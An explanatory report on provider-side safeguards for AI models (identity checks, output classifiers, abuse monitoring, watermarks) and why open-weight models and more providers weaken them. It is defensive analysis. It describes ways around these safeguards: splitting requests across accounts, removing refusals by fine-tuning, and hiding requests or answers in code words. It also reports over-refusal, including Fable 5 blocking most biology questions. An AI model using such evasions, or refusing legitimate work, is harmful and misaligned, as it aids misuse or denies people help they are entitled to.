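# Safety mitigations that only work while few providers control frontier models

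## How provider-side safeguards work and what they assume

Developers of large AI models try to keep people from using them for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons work and forged images. Training can teach a model to refuse such requests. While the model runs, a company also checks who is using it, scans requests and answers, and keeps a record. These checks require a company between the user and the model. In the early years of commercial language models, that was usually the case, and the company was most often the developer. Now more companies sell access to capable models, other firms run models they did not make, and anyone with the hardware can download models not far behind the best and run them without a provider. How much protection remains depends on the safeguard and on which part of the market has grown.

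### Weights, APIs and hosts

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else must send requests to someone who is running it.

Providers that keep a model's weights on their own machines usually offer access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text or images to the provider and gets the model's answer back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its GPT-3 models this way instead of publishing them: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. It had worried that people would use an earlier model, GPT-2, for disinformation, which is hard to prevent once the weights are public. The company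 wrote that releasing models through an API "feels inherently safer." With an API, it could approve customers and uses, review each application before launch, and cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer, so that users reach it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (Open-weight is not the same as open source. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, most such releases leave out the training code and the data.)

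*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes running an open-weight model on the user's own machine, on a machine rented from a general cloud company, and on a dedicated hosting platform. The hosting platform is a third-party host, which runs someone else's open-weight model for customers and knows which model it is running. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* counts such firms among "inference providers", meaning services that host and run models. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware one owns or rents, with no provider between the user and the weights. The word "provider" covers both the developer that serves its own closed model and the host that serves someone else's open one.

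### One request, five safeguards

Provider-side safeguards are controls that whoever runs a model applies from outside its weights. Suppose a fraudster wants a phishing email in a bank's name that asks customers to "confirm" their passwords, and a portrait of the bank's supposed security officer. He tries to get both from a company that runs a closed model and applies every safeguard of this kind in common use.

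A know-your-customer check (KYC, a term from banking) verifies who a customer is before or during access. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains that strong verification makes it difficult for one person to open many accounts. This makes a ban harder to dodge. Verification also lets a provider treat customers differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, some trusted users are exempt from filters that apply to everyone else.

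If a fraudster gets in, perhaps under a borrowed name, his request reaches an output classifier, a separate model that scores answers, and often requests too, and blocks the harmful ones. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are specially trained and can check an answer while the main model is still writing it, and stop it partway. Probes, which need the least computation, are small programs that look for telltale patterns in the main model's internal calculations. With all of these, a stricter setting catches more fraudsters but also turns away more bank employees who are writing a course on phishing.

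According to the Frontier Model Forum, one weakness of classifiers built from prompted language models is that people can split harmful work into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. For example, a fraudster might request a formal email template in one session, a more urgent wording in the next, and a portrait from a second account, and no single request need look harmful. Misuse monitoring is meant to catch what these classifiers miss. The provider searches across accounts and sessions for signs of abuse, such as odd patterns of API calls or access from unexpected places, and follows up with bans or reports to the authorities. Human reviewers may take the unclear cases, but this is slow and somewhat reduces users' privacy.

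Monitoring and later investigations both depend on records, so providers keep prompts, answers and account data for a time, a practice called abuse retention. If the bank's customers complain three weeks later, the provider can use the stored log to trace the email to an account and to find a pattern that its real-time filters missed. The provider also ends up storing many conversations that have nothing to do with fraud.

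Finally, the provider adds a watermark to the portrait. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark in generated content that a detector can find. In an image, it is a faint pattern across the pixels; in audio, a pattern in the sound wave; and in text, a slight bias in the choice of words. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper critical of restrictions on open models, watermarks cannot prevent misuse but make it less anonymous by connecting content to its source. Bengio and colleagues compare watermarks to fingerprints in a criminal investigation because both are useful even though people can tamper with or remove them.

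Providers stack these controls because each one lets some misuse through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls this approach defence in depth and includes blocking safeguards and monitoring among the layers. Providers usually build the five controls above outside the model's weights. The model's trained refusals are another layer, but they are part of the weights, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo them.

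### What has to be true for them to work

For any of this to protect the bank's customers, three conditions must hold:

1. The user must pass through an operator, meaning somebody else who runs the model.
2. The operator must apply the control.
3. No comparable model may be available without it.

A company can ensure that its own users pass through its servers and that its own classifier is switched on, but it cannot control what comparable models are available elsewhere. Large developers' safety policies now acknowledge this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the company's adoption of certain mitigations would effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will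 do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, citing a collective action problem: the overall danger depends on many developers, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

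Those conditions are sensible, and from a single company's perspective the reasoning behind such a clause is hard to fault. But the clause makes the conditions depend on each other, because once a comparable model is available without a control, every operator that still applies the control has a reason to relax it.

### More providers, more hosts, or no provider

People speak of AI "proliferating" as if it were one process. For safeguards it matters a good deal who the newcomers are.

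If the number of companies with a capable closed model grows from three to ten, every user still goes through a company that can run all five safeguards. But one lax company is enough to make a comparable model available without them, and the safeguards at the other nine then lose some of their value. This is the easiest of the changes to address, because a law or an industry agreement can reach ten companies with offices and legal departments.

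Third-party hosts multiply more easily, because they need not train anything. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of firms can sell access to it, competing on price, speed and possibly on how few questions they ask customers. Users still reach the model through an operator, but nothing guarantees that the operator applies the control, and it may lack the developer's classifiers or investigators. By default, the developer does not see what anyone does with the model. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with dedicated hosts, since these hosts know which models they run.

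When people host a model themselves, no provider checks their identity or reads their requests, and logs exist only if the user wants them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can usefully ship filters with open weights, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Developers also cannot recall open weights. They can stop distributing a model, but copies already downloaded keep working. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time of the paper.

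### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of providers matters even when all of them try hard to prevent misuse. Suppose each provider independently stops 95% of harmful attempts, a figure assumed for illustration. A user who tries *n* providers once each fails at all of them with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Providers tried | Each stops 95% | Each stops 99% | One has no control |
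|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 100% |

To hold a user's chance of getting through at 5% across twenty providers, each provider would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts, which means letting through roughly a twentieth of what it lets through now. If one provider stops nothing, a user who tries all twenty will get through, however good the other nineteen are. If that provider instead stops 50% of attempts and the others each stop 95%, the user still gets through 81% of the time.

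The same formula would apply to twenty attempts at a single provider, but that provider would see every attempt and could close the account after the third. When the attempts are spread over twenty companies, each company records only one refusal, which gives it little reason for suspicion. The formula therefore probably understates how much monitoring and stored logs weaken, because both depend on having many events visible in one place.

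The calculation also misleads by treating the attempts as independent. If all providers train their classifiers on similar data, the classifiers will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, a fraudster with one fixed prompt gets through everywhere or nowhere, so his chance stays at 5% no matter how many companies he tries. But fraudsters learn from each refusal and change their prompts, and shared blind spots then help them because a trick that works on one provider's model is more likely to work on the next. Bengio and colleagues add that people may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because the provider has more control and is watching.

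Providers also differ in what their models can do. Almost any model can write a plausible email from a bank, but perhaps only a few could find an unknown flaw in the bank's software. If the fraudster needed such a flaw, getting past the safeguards of a weaker model would gain him nothing. The *n* in the formula should therefore count only models capable of the task. For the hardest tasks, that number starts small and grows as other providers catch up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

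Users also face friction when they switch providers. Each new provider requires an account, a payment method and some time, and self-hosting a large model requires considerable hardware and skill. Suppose that half of the people who meet a refusal give up each time. The chance of getting through, over as many as twenty providers, then drops from 64% to just under 10%. Even a provider with no control does less harm on this assumption. If it is second on the user's list, he succeeds only a little over half the time, because he may give up before reaching it. The real rate of giving up is unknown, and surely differs between a bored teenager and a criminal group. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difference for downloads, where removing a model from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

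### Marginal risk

If people can already get unprotected models, releasing one more may not add much risk. The risk that a release adds to what existing tools allow is called marginal risk. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk the critical question about open models and judged the evidence on it quite limited.

Kapoor and colleagues then turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then assesses what risk open models add, how easily new defences could counter it, and which assumptions the assessment rests on. When they applied this procedure to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show on their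 own that open models had increased the risk.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" works through two cases and reaches different conclusions. It finds a low marginal risk from the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It finds a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software could already produce such images, but fine-tuned open models let people with no skill make them, and the guardrails that a closed provider can enforce are easy to get around on an open model. The paper's procedure has aged better than its finding on software flaws, which dates from February 2024 and needs redoing because it concerns models far weaker at this work than those of 2026.

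How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with a closed model behind good safeguards, but almost none compared with last month's open-weight release. Much of the dispute over open weights comes from this difference in baselines. Google applies the same logic to its own products, reasoning that the marginal risk of deploying one more model is likely low if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. That is true of each release taken singly, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 2% raise it by about 22% together, and if every developer compares its model only with the release just before it, nobody measures the total increase.

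### What concentration costs

All three conditions are easiest to meet when very few companies control capable models, but that concentration has its own risks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone who depends on it. When many products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model can also show up in all the products built on it at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that became a massive security problem because so much of the world relied on Intel and ARM processors. OpenAI has more to gain from concentration than most, yet even its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

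Keeping models closed also limits outside research. Researchers cannot examine the weights, and when a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Some safeguards also hinder legitimate studies. Researchers who want to simulate online behavior, including abuse, need a model that will produce abusive text, which most closed services suppress.

When only a few sets of frontier model weights exist and they are closely held, each is a very attractive target for theft. A thief who copied the weights of a leading closed model would have it without the provider's identity check, classifier, monitoring or log, and would have no reason to add a watermark. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

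## Identity checks: fraudulent accounts, copied models and the June 2026 nationality order

A company that cannot get a rival's model weights can still learn a good deal from the model's answers, but it needs accounts to collect them. A fraudster who wants a model to write phishing emails needs an account too. Both must first pass the provider's know-your-customer check. How much the check hinders them depends on what the provider asks for and how often.

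### What providers ask for

Paid services require customers to provide a means of payment. A provider can also ask for a phone number, record which country a connection comes from, or require a business to show that it exists. Matching a government identity document to a live photo is a stricter check than any of these.

| Check | What it establishes | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an impostor |
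|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Somebody can pay | Small, except for people without a card | Low, though a card used for many accounts links them |
| Phone number | The user controls a number | A minute and a little privacy | Low for one account, more for thousands |
| Region | Where the connection or card appears to be | None in a supported country, total exclusion elsewhere | Low, because an intermediary can stand in a supported country |
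| Organisation | A company or school stands behind the account | Paperwork and delay, worst for freelancers and new firms | Moderate, but one organisation can cover many users |
| Identity document | A particular person holds a genuine document | Minutes, a face photo, and trust in whoever stores it | High, because each ban uses up a person |

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes the document check for users of its Claude models. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. The check typically takes under five minutes, and an outside company, Persona, holds the images.

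The check takes only five minutes, but users also object to handing over their documents and images of their faces, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. When the checks began in April 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). The Miami Herald pointed out that the company's wording is broader, since it also allows for "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced a section on verification data for July 2026 that covers only consumer accounts. Business plans and the developer platform have separate terms, and Anthropic verifies some businesses as well as individuals.

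### The accounts behind 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's best-documented case of false identities involved other AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

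Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to how the three had obtained the material. It does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it said the campaigns broke both this restriction and its terms of service. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the phrase "distillation attacks" was confusing. *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises his argument that the phrase lumps a standard training method together with abuses such as identity spoofing. Identity checks can address only the spoofing.

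Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

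Anthropic's account is fairly specific, and the attribution is probably right. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, competes with all three firms, and used the episode to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

The three companies do not appear to have responded publicly to the February report. China's government did respond to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build its Kimi K3. The Ministry of Commerce said that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

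Anthropic attributed the fraudulent accounts to commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. These services spread traffic over many accounts and several platforms, and replace each account that a provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Identity checks at sign-up are a poor defence against these services because the person who passes the check isn't the one who uses the model.

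The number of exchanges per account matters as much as the strictness of the identity check. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. If a fraudulent account costs $10 to set up, the false identities cost $240,000 in total, or 1.5 cents per exchange. A stricter check that raises the price to $100 brings this to $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange, which a company might notice. But Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, and even at $100 an account Moonshot would have paid no more than 3 cents per exchange. (The dollar figures are assumptions and exclude charges for using the model.) A costly identity check therefore does little against a well-funded customer unless the provider also finds busy accounts quickly. The same $100 may be enough to stop a lone fraudster, who needs one or two accounts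 and has no budget for them.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that impostors had exploited most. The stricter checks will also burden honest students and small firms. The company also built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when classifiers on Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 detect a distillation request, a weaker model answers it.

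### Whether copied answers lead to unprotected models

Anthropic worried more about how the answers would be used afterwards. A developer that trains on them picks up some of the original model's skill. It can discard the refusals, and it never receives the identity check or the output classifier, since neither is part of an answer. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, people can use that model without an account and train further models on its outputs without deceiving any provider. A weak check at one closed provider could therefore help produce several models with no checks, which would make the checks at every other provider less useful.

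Downloaded models lack provider-side safeguards whether or not their developers used copied answers, so copying can only change how soon a given capability becomes available without those safeguards. The size of this effect depends on how much the copied answers speed up the developer.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. The model ranked second or third on two independent indexes of model quality. A week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation of American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) is sceptical that distillation explains K3's performance. It quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think that performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's doubt is more persuasive because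 K3 competes with OpenAI, which would gain from the opposite conclusion.

Lambert went further in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, judging that distillation from closed American models had made at most a relatively small contribution. He credited Moonshot's work on data, architecture and training, and cited the company's statement that the model turns computing into capability roughly 2.5 times as efficiently as its earlier Kimi K2. Lambert favours open models and had met the Kimi team, so he is not neutral either. The blogger thezvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, calling the model "somewhat distilled" and guessing that it was about six months behind the best closed ones.

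None of the three says that Moonshot did no distillation. They disagree about how much it contributed to the result, which outsiders cannot measure without the training data. The February counts allow a very rough estimate. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total was about 7 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of the more than ten trillion that large models train on. This percentage probably understates the effect, because Anthropic said the campaigns targeted reasoning and tool use, which models learn in late stages of training that need much less data. The count also ends five months before K3 appeared and covers only one provider.

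Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes three ways a developer with little computing power can make progress: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, and training on its rivals' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking the leaders, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Catching up is enough to weaken safeguards, because a closed provider's checks protect the public only until an open-weight model matches its own. If copied answers let an open-weight model catch up in five months instead of six, the public loses a month of protection. The evidence about K3 suggests that stricter identity checks could extend this protection somewhat, but would not have prevented the model.

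### The order of 12 June 2026

Four months after the distillation report, the US government asked Anthropic for a much harder kind of check. On 9 June, the company had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

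The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a certain activity. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, but extending one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. A report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order.

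A phone number, payment card or IP address can help show where a person is, but it can't establish nationality, because many foreigners live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. A passport shows nationality, but a driving licence, which Anthropic's document check also accepts, generally does not. Someone who presents a French passport may also be American. Ordinary US export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, so a provider would need to know whether this order did too.

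Business customers are harder still to check, because one contract may cover thousands of a company's employees, and an app developer may pass on requests from people Anthropic never deals with. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Ball, a former White House official according to LBC, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

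Anthropic could have built something like this with enough time, but the order took effect immediately. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same in all regions.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce had dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access for government testers and prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards, but nothing about nationality.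 The company also trained a new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A provider can enforce limits based on a short list of approved organisations.

People who lost access to Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models, which stayed online throughout. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report, so alternatives for the capability that prompted the order existed before the letter went out.

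Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew wide attention over the weekend of 20–21 June for matching Claude Opus 4.8 on multi-step tasks. Axios also reported that OpenAI had just made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 could not fully replace Fable 5. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute found its performance on narrow cybersecurity tasks closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. It lagged further behind on longer simulated attacks. The order therefore did deprive foreign users of some capability for nearly three weeks. But foreigners could download GLM-5.2 without an identity check, and so could anyone Anthropic had banned for abuse. Clark, who co-founded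 Anthropic, observes that most ideas for AI safety policy, including customer checks, assume that a small number of companies run closed models.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Anyone who downloads a model needs a machine to run it on, and many people rent one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identification duty rests on a 2021 order, which that revocation did not affect, but no final rule appears to have followed.

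Identity checks at cloud companies have some practical appeal. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips for weeks, and few companies can rent out that many. A cloud company can look closely at a customer of that size. Running the largest open-weight models also takes more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, many times the memory of a home computer, so most individuals who want to run it will have to rent machines or go through a host. Checks by cloud companies would at least attach a name to some of this use, though they would not show what anyone asked the model to do.

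People can run smaller models on hardware they already own, without a cloud company. Customers can also rent from companies outside American jurisdiction, which the US government has lately tried to reach through the chips they buy. In November 2026 it put Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Like an account check, a blacklist depends on knowing who the customer is, so the rule lists an alias, 7Road International, for two of the firms.

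EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that American restrictions now also cover some advanced computing outside China, and that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may slip to 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If that estimate is right, control over rented computing could delay new open-weight models more than stricter account checks would. American developers are also tightening access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, so it may be hard to tell which measure caused a delay.

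Cloud checks cannot cover hardware that a developer owns. In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). None of these measures affects weights that are already public.

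## Output classifiers: Claude Fable 5 compared with GLM-5.2

A provider that knows its customers still has to decide which of their requests to answer. Training the model to refuse settles many cases, and an output classifier that runs alongside the model on the provider's machines catches some of the rest. Two releases in June 2026 show how much depends on the classifier. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different classifiers, while people who download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can run it without a classifier.

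### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's filters. The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A constitution on chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. Without carefully written rules about what is permitted, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

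A language model that was not trained to refuse writes requests under each heading of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them, so the researchers do not have to collect real requests for weapons. Other programs translate and reword these examples and insert them into known jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

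An input classifier scores the user's prompt. Scoring the answer is harder because chat services show it word by word, so the classifier has to score it before it is finished. After each token *t*, the classifier estimates the probability *pₜ* that the complete answer will be harmful. The service cuts the answer off as soon as *pₜ* exceeds the provider's threshold *c*, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. Suppose the estimates after four successive sentences are 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 stops the answer at the fourth sentence. A threshold of 0.3 stops it at the third, but also cuts off more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework.

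### How well the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

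That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be used in a product. The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested a stricter system than the one with the tolerable refusal rate.

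A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the older design. Attackers scattered pieces of a request through a long harmless text, or had the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that never saw the question. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32% under another. But the size of the drop varied considerably, so a better attack might weaken the model less.

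The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt, but the classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a probe in front of it that reads the main model's internal calculations and adds little computation. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because a probe and a text classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two text classifiers are.

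Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the finished system. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needs 3.5% as much computing as the older classifiers. If those added about a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, the new system adds less than 1%.

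Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The new design also accounts for less of the drop in false refusals than a comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the older design, rebuilt for the 2026 tests, flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. The cost saving is the more impressive advance, and it matters most for companies that compete on price.

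### One model sold as two products

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic wrote at the launch that when a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified. Approved users of Mythos 5 get the same model without the cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that keeps the cybersecurity classifier but removes the biology one. It could offer all these versions from one set of weights because the differences are in the software around the model.

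That software greatly changes what a user can do. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 at exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 ends up handling these tasks. An attacker who gets an account therefore still receives some help, but no more than he could have got from the older model.

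Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty on Fable 5's classifiers, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. The bypass in the Amazon report came to light within three days of the launch, but Anthropic could update the filter for every user at once because it ran on the company's side.

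This caution also inconvenienced legitimate users. Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%, which could still be a hundred times the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, 0.05% of requests, though the units differ because one session can contain many requests. Much of the gap probably comes from scope, since the earlier classifiers looked for help with weapons, while Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, including questions about lab results and symptoms. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

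In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter. The company had rewritten the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Rewording the rules won't fully solve their problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may need the same answer.

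### What GLM-5.2 refused

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A model that refuses every task in a benchmark probably also refuses some defenders.

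*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports more detailed tests of the model, with less uniform results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when they gave it ten exploit-development tasks to carry out step by step, with no stated bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

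Differences in how the tasks were worded could explain why SaferAI saw no refusals and CAISI saw many. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse people who say they are criminals. Competent criminals do not say this, so the result on the ten exploit tasks is more worrying.

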